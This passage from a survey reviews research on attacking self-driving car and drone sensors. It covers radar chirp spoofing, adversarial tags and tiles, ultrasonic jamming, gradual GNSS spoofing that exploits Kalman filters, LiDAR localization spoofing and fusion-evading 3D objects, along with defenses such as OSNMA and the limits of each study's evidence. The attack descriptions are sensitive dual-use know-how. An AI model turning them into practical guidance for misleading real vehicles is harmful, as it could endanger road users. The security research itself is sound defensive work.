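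In *Who is in Control?*, Sun and colleagues had already placed stationary attackers beside the road. The attackers had no physical access to the radar and did not need to know the car's perception software. However, they had to know the type of radar in advance, including the slope and number of its chirps and the timing of its frames.

#### Returning the radar's own signal

In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues (2023) avoided the timing problem by returning the victim's own chirps at a shifted frequency. Their device estimates the chirp slope from the signal it receives, so the attacker doesn't need to know the radar's settings in advance. Very small adjustments to the shift change the object's apparent speed but hardly affect its apparent distance, so the attacker can control the two separately.

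The team used a commercial 24 GHz radar at distances of 30 to 100 meters. With the radar and the attacker's car stationary and 35 meters apart, they made the car appear to be 25, 15 and 5 meters away. They then mounted the radar on a moving car and put the device on a tripod. In this test they aimed to add 30 meters to the distance and 2 meters per second to the speed, and they used a LiDAR to record the true values.

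Over more than 400 measurements, the radar's distance and speed readings typically differed from the attacker's chosen values by 1.8% and 2.7%. Vennam and colleagues report these results as success rates of 98% and 97%, but no driving software acted on the readings, so the rates do not show how often a car would have braked. The attacker also could not change the object's direction from the radar, so a car in the next lane would still appear to be in the next lane.

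#### Learning an unknown radar

Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, developed a black-box attack that can add false objects, hide real ones, or make a real car seem to move by doing both at once. The attacker listens to about six frames, estimates the signal's slope and timing, and predicts when the next frame will begin. The attacker still needs to know the position and speed of the victim and of any car to be hidden. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) found that an off-the-shelf radar can identify and track a victim's signal, which makes the listening step easier.

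The *MadRadar* attack hides a car by surrounding it with a patch of clutter, which raises the radar's detection threshold there. Radars already have filters against interference from other cars, but these generally detect brief disturbances in the received signal. Hunt and colleagues argue that such filters would miss their attack because its signal still looks like an ordinary echo when the filters are applied.

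They tested the attack on a 77 GHz radar only in simulation, since suitable equipment would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. The attack successfully added a false object to more than 90% of the attacked frames, and in about nine-tenths of those the object was within 1.3 meters of the chosen distance. The hiding attack worked much better on cars more than about 25 meters away, probably because nearer cars return stronger echoes.

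The physical prototype ran at 1.5 GHz, and the victim radar could not separate objects less than about 6 meters apart. In 90% of trials, the false object appeared within 9.7 meters of the intended distance. In one outdoor test, the team placed the attacker and victim 15 meters apart and had a real car drive away at about 20 mph. The attack began when the car was 50 meters away, and the radar immediately lost it. In another run, the same car seemed to turn around and approach.

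The team also tried the attack between moving vehicles, with the attacker driving ahead at about 30 mph and the victim following at 10 mph. Until the attack stopped, the victim's radar missed the car pulling away and falsely detected one approaching. The method can therefore work between moving vehicles, but the test used a low-frequency prototype, so it is unclear how well the attack would work against a production radar. The victim radar's readings did not control either vehicle.

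### Tags and tiles that change the echo

An attacker can also alter an echo by placing a material or a shaped surface where the radar will scan. Such an object transmits nothing and needs no timing, but someone has to put it in the right place beforehand.

In *MetaWave*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) made tags that absorb radar waves, reflect them strongly or change their polarization, the direction in which the waves vibrate. An absorbing tag weakens an object's echo, while a reflective one can mask a nearby object or create a false one. The radar equation suggests that absorption reduces detection range much less than it reduces echo power. If a covering removes 90% of an echo's power, the radar's detection range for the object falls only to $0.1^{1/4}$, or 56%, of its former value, so a car detectable from 100 meters would still be detectable from 56 meters.

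Chen and colleagues tested the tags in 20 indoor and outdoor settings, usually with the object 4 meters from a small 24 GHz sensor. On the first attempt, they falsified distance in 97% of trials, direction in 96% and speed in 91%. They counted a distance attack as successful if the sensor missed the object, detected a false one or misjudged the distance by more than 0.9 meters, so the 97% can include trials in which the sensor still detected the object.

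The more realistic tests had the sensor on the front of a sedan:

- A tag covering a rock 3 meters away hid it with an average success rate of 88%.
- A tag disguised as a house-rental sign at the roadside made the sensor miss a pedestrian in front of the car 89% of the time.
- A tag hanging from a drone about 1.5 meters away made the sensor detect a large stationary object 95% of the time.

The attacker had to know the radar's frequency and bandwidth, which manufacturers often publish, and the layout of the scene, but not the detection software. When the researchers placed tags by judgment, fewer than 5% of attempts falsified distance or direction, compared with over 99% when they planned the placement with a simulator. The tests used short distances and a cheap sensor, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would work against a commercial radar on a car approaching at road speed.

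#### Hiding a car from a neural network

Some radar systems replace a simple threshold with a neural network that learns the pattern of strong and weak reflections a car or pedestrian produces. In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) found that this protects against conventional false signals but enables another attack. When they added a conventional false signal to the radar data, the network missed the target car only 15% of the time, because the car's own pattern was still there. They then changed that pattern with small metal tiles, each tilted to reflect a chosen amount of the radar's signal back to it.

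The researchers put two panels of tiles, disguised as a pizza advertisement, on the back of a parked sedan. The panels covered 0.06 square meters. The researchers then drove another car toward the sedan 40 times, from 20 meters away to 2, in four places. The network detected the sedan in 95% of frames without the tiles and 7% with them.

| Distance to the parked car | Detected without tiles | Detected with tiles |
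|---|---|---|
| 14–20 m | 89% | 0% |
| 8–14 m | 95% | 0% |
| 2–8 m | 97% | 20% |

All detections under attack were from within 8 meters, about half the stopping distance at 30 mph, so they would have come too late to prevent a crash. The same method, with tiles inside a backpack, reduced detections of a pedestrian from 89% to 5%.

In these white-box attacks, Zhu and colleagues had the recognition model and a three-dimensional model of the car, and calculated the tiles to suit both. The panels still hid a different sedan in 88% of frames, but in simulation they hid an SUV in only 38%. Against three other recognition models, they worked 50% to 72% of the time. As in the other tests, the team measured what the radar system detected but did not let it brake the car.

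Later work extends passive attacks beyond a single radar. *mmVanish* (2025) adapts hiding tags to several radars at once. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) presents objects that deceive a system combining radar with other sensors.

### Changing the chirps at random

A radar can make its signal harder to imitate by randomly changing when its frames begin, the starting frequency of its chirps, or their slope, but each change hinders only some attacks.

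Random timing works against false objects from a transmitter because every microsecond of timing error moves such an object by 150 meters. When Hunt and colleagues varied the start of each frame by up to about 3 microseconds, their attack could no longer put objects where they wanted. They then modified the attack to recognize the random timing and spread clutter over about 1,000 meters of distance and a wide range of speeds, and the radar again failed to detect the real car. Clutter over such a large area should at least be easier to notice than a small patch around one car. Random pulse timing in LiDAR is also weak against removal attacks.

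Changing the radar's starting frequency does not stop *mmSpoof*, because its device returns whatever chirp it receives. Briefly pausing transmission to listen for signals that should not be there does not stop it either, because the device then has nothing to return and sends nothing.

Varying the radar's slope is a better defense against this attack. A 2 MHz shift moves an object's apparent position by 10 meters when the slope is 30 MHz per microsecond, but by only 5 meters when it is 60. If the radar changes its slope faster than the attacker can estimate it, the false distance jumps around. Vennam and colleagues suggest changing the slope with every chirp, but warn that this would greatly complicate the radar's processing. According to Hunt and colleagues, no commercial car radar in 2023 randomly varied its slope and timing from frame to frame.

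Randomly changing the chirp offers little protection against tags and tiles, which do not depend on predicting it. A second radar in another frequency band would help against the *mmSpoof* device, which affects only the band it was built for. It may help less against tags, since some materials absorb or reflect a wide range of frequencies. High-resolution radar can reveal that a false object lacks the shape of a car, though the *TileMask* results show that shape recognition can also be attacked.

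### Ultrasonic sensors

An ultrasonic sensor measures distance by timing an echo, as LiDAR does, but sound travels at only about 343 meters per second, so the echo from an object 1 meter away takes nearly 6 milliseconds to return. If an attacker's false echo is off by a tenth of a millisecond, the object appears less than 2 centimeters from where the attacker intended. With radar, the same timing error would shift the object by 15 kilometers. Timing a false echo precisely enough is therefore far easier with ultrasonic sensors than with radar, and the attacker mainly has to make the signal resemble the sensor's own.

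In 2016, Yan and colleagues used ultrasound to spoof and jam vehicle sensors, according to a reading report from KAIST, a South Korean university. Spoofing made a sensor detect obstacles that were not there. Jamming could make real obstacles undetectable, or force a car to stop while it was parking itself. If the software treats a missing echo as free space, the car may hit something, but software that recognizes the interference can stop the car.

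Slides from the security conference TROOPERS (2019) list a third method, cancellation, in which the attacker sends an inverted copy of the echo so that the two sound waves cancel out. The copy has to match the echo's strength and arrive within a few millionths of a second of it, so cancellation is harder than jamming, especially if the car is moving.

The harm from all three is limited because these sensors are mainly used for parking, when cars move slowly. A false obstacle may leave a car stuck in a parking space. Hiding a real obstacle is more serious if the obstacle is a child behind the car.

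## False position from satellite, inertial and map-matching attacks

A self-driving car needs to know its own position as well as what is around it. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) explains that in Baidu's Apollo, perception finds obstacles, and localization alone determines whether the car has strayed from its lane. An attacker who falsifies the position can therefore send the car off the road even if its cameras and LiDAR detect every object correctly.

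### How a false satellite signal takes over a receiver

A GNSS receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive and converts that time into a distance. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, which changes every distance by the same amount:

$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - x \rVert + cb$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the measured distance to satellite $i$, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ is the receiver's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the clock error. With signals from four satellites, the receiver can solve for the three coordinates of $x$ and for $b$. If one signal seems to arrive 10 nanoseconds late, the measured distance to that satellite grows by 3 meters.

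A receiver times a signal by sliding its own copy of the satellite's code back and forth until the two match best. It then tracks this point of strongest match, called the correlation peak. Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so an attacker can easily overpower them. *SPREE* (2016), a paper on a spoofing-resistant receiver, explains that the receiver then locks onto the stronger signal and ignores the real one.

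A sudden jump in position might give the attack away, so a careful attacker takes over gradually. *A GPS spoofing detection and classification correlator-based technique using the LASSO* (2020) describes the sequence. The attacker first matches the real signals so closely that the false and real peaks coincide and the calculated position does not change. As the false signal gains power, the receiver begins to follow it. The attacker then slowly shifts the timing, which moves the calculated position away from the true one. To do this, the attacker must know where the victim's antenna is, which is harder when the victim is a car in traffic.

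In June 2012, University of Texas researchers took control of an $80,000 drone from about half a kilometer away at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, as they recount in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. According to Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Drone Hack*, the false signal made the drone's receiver calculate that it was rising straight up, so the drone descended. A car that wrongly calculates that it has drifted right will likewise steer left.

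### How a Kalman filter weighs a false position

Most self-driving cars combine satellite positions with other measurements, commonly in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the car's position from its last estimate and its inertial sensor, then corrects the prediction when a new satellite or LiDAR position arrives. For a single coordinate, the correction is:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{prediction} + K(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

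$P$ is the uncertainty of the prediction and $R$ is the uncertainty of the measurement, both expressed as variances. If the two are equal, $K$ is 0.5, and a satellite position that is off by 1 meter moves the estimate by 0.5 meters. If $P$ is nine times $R$, $K$ is 0.9, and the same false position moves the estimate by 0.9 meters.

Filters usually also reject measurements that are too far from the prediction. A common test rejects a measurement when

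$$\frac{(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction})^2}{P+R} > 3.84$$

Uncertainty weakens this protection too, as an example with made-up values shows:

| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the prediction, $P$ | 0.01 m² | 0.09 m² |
| Uncertainty of the satellite position, $R$ | 0.01 m² | 0.01 m² |
| Weight of the satellite position, $K$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Largest error the test accepts | 0.28 m | 0.62 m |
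| Resulting shift in the estimate | 0.14 m | 0.56 m |

The filter with higher uncertainty accepts a larger error and gives it more weight, so a single false position can move its estimate four times as far.

Jamming can contribute to the same problem. While a receiver has no satellite signal, the filter's uncertainty tends to grow, so the filter gives more weight to the first position it receives afterward.

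### Waiting until the other sensors are uncertain

Shen and colleagues used this weakness against Apollo's localization software, which combines GPS, LiDAR and inertial measurements and is typically accurate to about 5 centimeters. The software receives one GPS position and five LiDAR positions per second. If each LiDAR position removes half of the remaining error, only 3% of the shift from a false GPS position is left when the next one arrives. If each removes a tenth, 59% is left, and the attacker can add to it.

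The team first used a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, to search for the largest error that false GPS positions could cause in 10 seconds. In 76% of the periods tested, sensor fusion kept the error below the 0.9 meters needed to send a car off a local road, even with the most effective false positions. In 14%, however, the error exceeded 2 meters. In artificial data without sensor noise, it never exceeded 8 centimeters.

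In the vulnerable periods, the error grew exponentially. The filter has no true position to check against, so its rejection test compares each measurement with the filter's own prediction. Once the false GPS positions had pulled that prediction far enough from the true position, the filter rejected the accurate LiDAR positions as errors. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect, and found it most closely associated with high uncertainty in the filter's estimate and in the LiDAR position.

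An attacker outside the car cannot see these uncertainties but can watch how the car moves. In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker follows the victim in another vehicle and shifts the victim's GPS position by a small, constant distance. Normally the car hardly reacts. If it drifts noticeably within its lane, the filter is probably giving GPS too much weight, and the attacker then multiplies the false distance by a constant factor every second.

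The researchers tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives, usually allowing two minutes for each attack. They counted an attack as successful if the position error became large enough to send the car off the road or into the oncoming lane.

| Test | Recorded drives | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best settings for each drive, lowest result | All six | 97% | 91% |
| Settings chosen using other drives, average | Five | 84% | 81% |
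| Spoofing errors three times the expected size | Sunnyvale only | 84% | 74% |
| Small, constant false distance only | Sunnyvale only | 14% | 7% |
| Growing false distance only | Sunnyvale only | 10% | 5% |
| Random false positions | Sunnyvale only | 4% | 0.2% |

The results in the first row are the most favorable to the attacker, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing how they performed on each drive. The second row covers a more realistic case, in which the attacker has practiced on the same model of car, for example by taking rides in a robotaxi. Either stage of the attack was far less effective alone, so the timing mattered.

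Shen and colleagues also let Apollo's control software respond to the false position. When they adjusted the Sunnyvale recording for the car's steering, the success rates were 97% and 94%. In simulations with the full driving stack, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other.

The team put false positions directly into the software instead of attacking a real car, partly because of the legal restrictions on GPS spoofing. It assumed that an attacker could control these positions to within about 6 centimeters, or about 17 centimeters in the test with larger errors. Zhang and colleagues, in the survey that traced errors through the driving stack, say that real GPS spoofing is often accurate only to within meters. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of a weakness in the filter than of an attack that would work on the road.

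It is also unclear how many cars share the weakness. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other Kalman filters, but those were built for general robotics and had errors of more than a meter without an attack. Random false positions also sent cars using those filters off the road in over 95% of attempts. Apollo's was the only production-quality filter publicly available, so the researchers could not test those of companies such as Waymo.

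*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a sophisticated attacker could evade the filter by making the false route fit both the road network and the car's actual movements. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, look for the gap that gradual spoofing usually opens between the satellite track and the motion the car's own sensors measure. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes camera-based lane detection as a defense against FusionRipper, since that attack succeeds only by moving the car out of its lane.

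### False landmarks for LiDAR and cameras

A LiDAR can locate a car without satellites by matching each new scan to a map or to earlier scans. The software looks for the shift and rotation $T$ that best align the two:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \sum_i e(Tp_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is a point in the new scan and $e$ is its distance from the nearest matching surface after the software has moved the point by $T$. The reliability of the position estimate depends on the shape of the surroundings. The software can use a long, plain wall to work out the car's distance from the wall, but not how far the car has traveled along it. A few posts or corners may supply that information, and the estimate becomes unreliable if an attacker hides them.

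In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) calculated which points in a scan matter most and where along a route those points lie close together. A single laser device can falsify a section of the scan about 80° wide. Between buildings, the important points are spread in many directions, so enough remain outside that section for the vehicle to locate itself. In open areas, one device can often affect nearly all of them because they lie close together.

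The team tested the attack outdoors on a ground vehicle with a Velodyne VLP-32c, using a device up to 50 meters away. It measured the average error (root mean square) in the path calculated by three localization programs:

| Program | Removing points | Injecting a false wall |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The removal attack caused errors of at least 4.2 meters in all three programs, more than the width of a typical lane. On a local road, an error of only about 0.3 meters can make a car touch a lane line, so the smaller errors from injection would also be dangerous. Injection was the more harmful attack in simulation, but on the real vehicle the device could falsify only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 scan lines.

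The conditions favored the attacker. The vehicle followed a known route, as an autonomous bus might, and used only LiDAR to locate itself. The researchers also limited the LiDAR's range to 50 meters so that some places would be more vulnerable than others. *SLAMSpoof* suggests two defenses, adding an inertial sensor and using pulse fingerprinting, which the VLP-32c lacks. The road tests at 60 km/h weaken the case for fingerprinting.

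Adding an inertial sensor did not solve the problem either. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata and colleagues attacked three localization programs, two of which combine LiDAR with inertial measurements. They chose places with many buildings and other features, where a fixed false wall has little effect. Their improved attack shapes the false wall so that all its points bias the position estimate in the same direction. It also moves the wall between scans, slowly enough that the software still matches it to the wall in the previous scan, and the small errors accumulate.

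In simulations at 100 places along each of three routes, this caused a position error of at least 3 meters 87% of the time, compared with 23% for a fixed wall. In an indoor test with a real laser, the success rate was nearly 100% for all three programs, but that rate comes from running the software 100 times on each recording, not from 100 separate laser attacks. The test used the older VLP-16, and Nagata and colleagues expect LiDARs with random timing or fingerprints to be harder to attack this way.

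Their proposed defense, ISD-SLAM, keeps the inertial estimate separate so that the false scans cannot affect it. The defense compares the direction and speed calculated from the LiDAR with those from the inertial sensors, which may include wheel sensors:

$$D = w_d E_d + w_s E_s$$

$E_d$ and $E_s$ are the disagreements in direction and speed, and $w_d$ and $w_s$ are their weights. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the vehicle ignores the LiDAR position and navigates by its inertial sensors. It restarts the LiDAR matching when the attack ends.

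In simulation, 96% of the system's detections were correct, and it detected 97% of the errors caused by the attack. It prevented the sharp rise in position error that occurred without the defense. The researchers did not test it on a vehicle, and they say the weights are hard to choose for an unknown route. Inertial navigation is also accurate only for a short time. For example, an uncorrected, constant error of 0.05 meters per second squared in measured acceleration puts the position off by 2.5 meters after 10 seconds and 10 meters after 20. Wheel sensors can slow this drift, but a long attack would still be a problem.

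#### Patterns and lights that mislead cameras

A vehicle can also locate itself by matching features in camera images to a map or to earlier images. An attacker can add a printed pattern that the software mistakes for other features. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and others in which nearly invisible patterns caused substantial errors in both the map and the estimated position. Lou and others used a single roadside flashlight or printed pattern to corrupt the map that a car was building as it drove. Such an error could mislead the car even if its estimated coordinates were correct.

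Many drones have a downward-facing camera that measures their movement over the ground. Projected light or a laser can create features that the software mistakes for fixed points on the ground, and the drone then drifts. According to Zhang and colleagues, this works mainly indoors or at low altitude. On a vehicle with LiDAR, the false camera position may have little influence on the combined position estimate.

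### Sound and radio interference in inertial sensors

Sound can make an inertial sensor register false motion only if it matches the natural frequency of the sensor's moving parts. Electromagnetic interference can have a similar effect by adding a false voltage to the sensor's circuits or wiring. Researchers have also used high-power laser pulses to make gyroscopes vibrate, though only in a laboratory.

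A drone relies on its inertial sensor to stay level, so such an error can quickly upset it. Suppose a gyroscope falsely registers a rotation of 10 degrees per second and the drone rotates the other way to compensate. If nothing corrects the error, the drone has tilted by 10 degrees after one second. At that angle, if it maintains its height, it accelerates sideways at about 1.7 meters per second squared.

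Zhang and colleagues consider the practical danger limited because the source of the sound or interference has to be close to the sensor and precisely aligned with it. Background noise, padding, shielding and the sensor's mounting can also weaken the effect. Flight controllers such as Pixhawk carry several inertial sensors with different natural frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to affect them all equally. These differences may help less against electromagnetic interference, which does not depend on vibration and could enter wiring that the sensors share.

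### Interference recorded at sea and in the air

Unlike most attacks in this field, satellite interference is common outside experiments. The clearest large-scale evidence of spoofing comes from ships. Most large vessels broadcast their GPS position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) examined AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

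Researchers looked for ships that appeared to be on land, to travel faster than 60 knots, or to be more than 5 kilometers from where a Kalman filter predicted. They counted an episode only if at least 70% of a ship's reports over half an hour were implausible. They then looked for places where many ships had these episodes at once, since a faulty transmitter or a crew hiding its location would affect only one ship. They found 31 of these places, and at least 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing.

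The 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues had found the same pattern of false positions at that location in January 2025. They also found persistent spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war disrupted shipping there.

The study measures crude spoofing over large areas. Its 5-kilometer threshold is far too high to detect an attack like FusionRipper, which moves one vehicle by a few meters. The hotspots show that ships often receive false positions, but not how often anyone carries out precise attacks on individual vehicles.

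Other figures combine jamming and spoofing. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. That count comes from the company GPSPatron, and the agency does not say how many of the ships were spoofed. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on January 29, 2026, involving seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach.

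The evidence from aviation is thinner. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reports in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) that GPS interference affected Dutch aviation on November 9, 2026. It attributes the interference to jamming, probably from a Russian ship. In *Chasing Lightning*, Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026) traced scores of brief but powerful interference events over Europe, Greenland and Canada since 2019 to Russian early warning satellites, but they attribute most of the recent worldwide increase in interference to sources on or near the ground.

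Governments have started to treat the problem as routine. In 2025, the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly called for the protection of satellite signals. In October 2026, Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* reported that the UK government had advised ships to prepare for disruption and practice navigating by other means.

These reports concern crewed ships and aircraft, not self-driving cars or autonomous drones. A crew can check a suspicious position against radar or landmarks, although the case of the *MSC Antonia* shows that this does not always prevent an accident. An autonomous vehicle can do the same only if its designers built in that check.

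### What authenticated signals can and cannot prevent

Civilian satellite navigation signals have traditionally carried no proof of their origin. Galileo, the European system, now offers a free way to check, called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), for receivers that support it. The European Union declared OSNMA operational in July 2025.

With OSNMA, the satellites send authentication codes along with data about their orbits and clocks. The system computes each code from the data and a secret key, which it reveals later. The receiver stores the data and the code, waits for the key, and then uses it to check that the code matches the data. An attacker who receives the key can't use it to forge codes, because the receiver rejects any code that arrives after the key's release. To tell whether a code is late, the receiver needs roughly correct time from another source.

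The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain:

$$k_{i-1} = h(k_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the new key, $k_{i-1}$ is the previous key, and $h$ is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can therefore check that a new key leads back to an earlier trusted one, without being able to work out the next key from the old ones.

Authentication codes prevent an attacker from inventing satellite data, but they don't protect the signals' arrival times, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Shen and colleagues point out that authenticated signals remain open to replay attacks, in which an attacker records real signals and sends them again. If a relay rebroadcasts everything its antenna picks up, every measured distance grows by the same amount. The victim's receiver treats the shared delay as a clock error and calculates the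 position of the relay's antenna instead of its own. To create a different false position, the attacker has to delay the satellites' signals by different amounts, which is harder.

OSNMA also covers only Galileo. A receiver that combines Galileo with unauthenticated GPS signals can still calculate a false position unless it gives priority to the authenticated signals or checks the two against each other. Authentication does not protect against jamming, which prevents the receiver from picking up the signals.

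## Attacks on systems that combine several sensors

FusionRipper succeeded by waiting until one sensor outweighed the others in the car's estimate of its position. Obstacle detection also combines sensors, usually a camera and a LiDAR, so an attacker who has fooled one of them still has to get the error through the fusion step. More generally, Zhang and colleagues state that a false reading reaches the later stages of the driving software only if it dominates the fusion.

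### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares their results. The camera's detector draws flat boxes on the image, while the LiDAR's detector places three-dimensional boxes in space. The software knows how the two sensors are mounted, so it can calculate where each LiDAR box would appear in the image. It then measures how well the projected LiDAR box $A$ overlaps the camera box $B$:

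$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area of } A \cap B}{\text{area of } A \cup B} > \tau$$

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If it exceeds the threshold $\tau$, the software treats them as one object. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and one is shifted 20 pixels sideways. They share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a 40-pixel shift it falls to 0.43, and the boxes no longer match at a threshold of 0.5.

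Apollo and Autoware use hand-written rules to decide what to do with a box that has no match under the overlap rule, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Engineers can inspect these rules, add safety measures to them and replace one detector without retraining the other.

Early fusion combines camera and LiDAR data before detecting objects. One network extracts features, such as edges and textures, from the image, and another does the same for the LiDAR point cloud. The software aligns the two sets of features, often on a grid that shows the scene from above, and a single detector looks for objects in the combined data. This detector can recognize a distant pedestrian from a few pixels and a few LiDAR points, even if neither would be enough alone. But it learns from training data how much weight to give each sensor, so no written rule determines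 what happens when the sensors disagree.

### What agreement blocks and what it lets through

With late fusion, a designer has to choose how many sensors must detect an object before the car reacts to it. Let $p_C$ be the probability that an attack fools the camera's detector and $p_L$ the probability that it fools the LiDAR's. If the software requires both detectors to agree, a false object has to fool both of them, but a real object disappears as soon as either one misses it:

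$$P(\text{false object accepted}) = p_C\,p_L \qquad\qquad P(\text{real object hidden}) = 1-(1-p_C)(1-p_L)$$

If the software accepts an object that either detector finds, the two formulas change places. The table uses a made-up success rate of 80% against each sensor:

| Sensors under attack | Attacker's aim | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | Inject a false object | 0% | 80% |
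| LiDAR only | Hide a real object | 80% | 0% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Inject a false object | 64% | 96% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Hide a real object | 96% | 64% |

The zeros depend on the assumption that the other sensor makes no mistakes. In practice, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor also accepts the false alarms of both, and Uber worried enough about false alarms to delay its car's emergency braking.

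A third sensor lets the software decide by majority vote. If it accepts only objects that at least two of the camera, LiDAR and radar detect, an attack on one sensor can neither create a false object nor hide a real one. But an attacker who fools each sensor 80% of the time, independently of the others, would still succeed at either aim in about 90% of attempts. The vote also works only for objects that all three sensors can detect reliably, and radar is poor at identifying objects.

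Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the sensors fail independently. In general, the chance of fooling both is

$$P(\text{both fooled}) = p_C \; P(\text{LiDAR fooled} \mid \text{camera fooled})$$

If a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each miss 10% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1% of the time. If the LiDAR detector misses half of the pedestrians that the camera detector misses, this rises to 5%, and if they always fail together, it is 10%. Some misses overlap even without an attacker, because a distant or partly hidden pedestrian produces few pixels and few LiDAR points. An attacker can increase the overlap by designing one object to fool both detectors.

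### One object that deceives several sensors

Cao and colleagues altered an object's shape to fool a camera and a LiDAR together, since shape affects both the pixels in the image and the points in the scan. A sticker hardly changes a point cloud, and when they began their work nobody had shown that a laser aimed at a LiDAR would also fool a camera's detector. Using a separate attack on each sensor would require close coordination.

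They began with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and simulated how it would appear to both sensors. A program then moved points on its surface to make both detectors less confident that anything was there:

$$\min_{S'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L_C(t(S')) + L_L(t(S'))\big] + \lambda L_r(S', S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(S', S) \le \epsilon$$

Here $S$ is the original shape and $S'$ the altered one. $L_C$ and $L_L$ are the confidence of the camera and LiDAR detectors, averaged over different positions and rotations $t$, as in expectation over transformation. $L_r$ penalizes rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look suspicious, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. The surface could move by at most $\epsilon$, usually 2 centimeters in each direction.

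The LiDAR's detector made this search difficult. To save time, such detectors divide space into cells and summarize the points in each one. Moving a point slightly does not change its cell unless the point crosses a boundary, so the program cannot calculate which small changes would help. Cao and colleagues replaced the abrupt switch between cells with a smooth approximation. Their method hid the cone in all 100 test scenes, while a trial-and-error search without the approximation succeeded in 9 and random dents of similar size in 8.

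The researchers counted these attacks as successful only if both detectors missed the object. Such an object gets past even a rule that accepts either sensor, because neither has anything to report. Their tests ranged from recorded scenes to a simulated drive:

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone added by computer to recorded camera and LiDAR data | Detected in 100 of 100 scenes | Detected in 0 of 100 scenes |
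| Full-size printed cube, scanned by a real LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Small printed cone, real camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Apollo driving toward a cone at 30 km/h in a simulator | 0 of 100 runs ended in a collision | 100 of 100 runs ended in a collision |

The third test used a cone at less than one-sixth scale on a miniature road. At full scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 meters from the sensors, so this test does not show that a real cone would stay hidden while a car approached. In the computer-generated tests, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time at distances from 5 to 35 meters. No test put a full-size object in front of a moving car with both sensors.

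The attack was white-box, but toy cars designed to fool one pair of detectors also fooled other pairs about 75% of the time. All the systems used late fusion. Retraining one camera detector on altered objects reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 69%, and the best of four methods for filtering the sensor data reduced it to 66%.

#### The same attack with and without fusion

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, tested early fusion and measured what it added. They designed an object to sit on a car's roof and hide the car, optimizing its shape and colors so that a single object would work on every car in a dataset. They digitally added it to recordings from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and Xenith, a larger dataset from North American cities.

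In some tests they optimized the object against only one sensor's part of the network, although it always appeared in both the image and the scan. An attack succeeded if it hid the car or created a false object elsewhere:

| Detector | Object optimized against | Success on KITTI | Success on Xenith |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33% | 33% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Nothing (random shape and colors) | 8% | 9% |
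| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 10% | 15% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Camera | 28% | 50% |
| Camera and LiDAR | Both | 35% | 50% |

Combining camera and LiDAR data was a good defense against the object designed to fool LiDAR, which did little better than a random object on KITTI. But adding the camera gave attackers an easier target. When they exploited the camera, the fused detector was about as vulnerable as the LiDAR-only detector on KITTI and considerably more vulnerable on Xenith.

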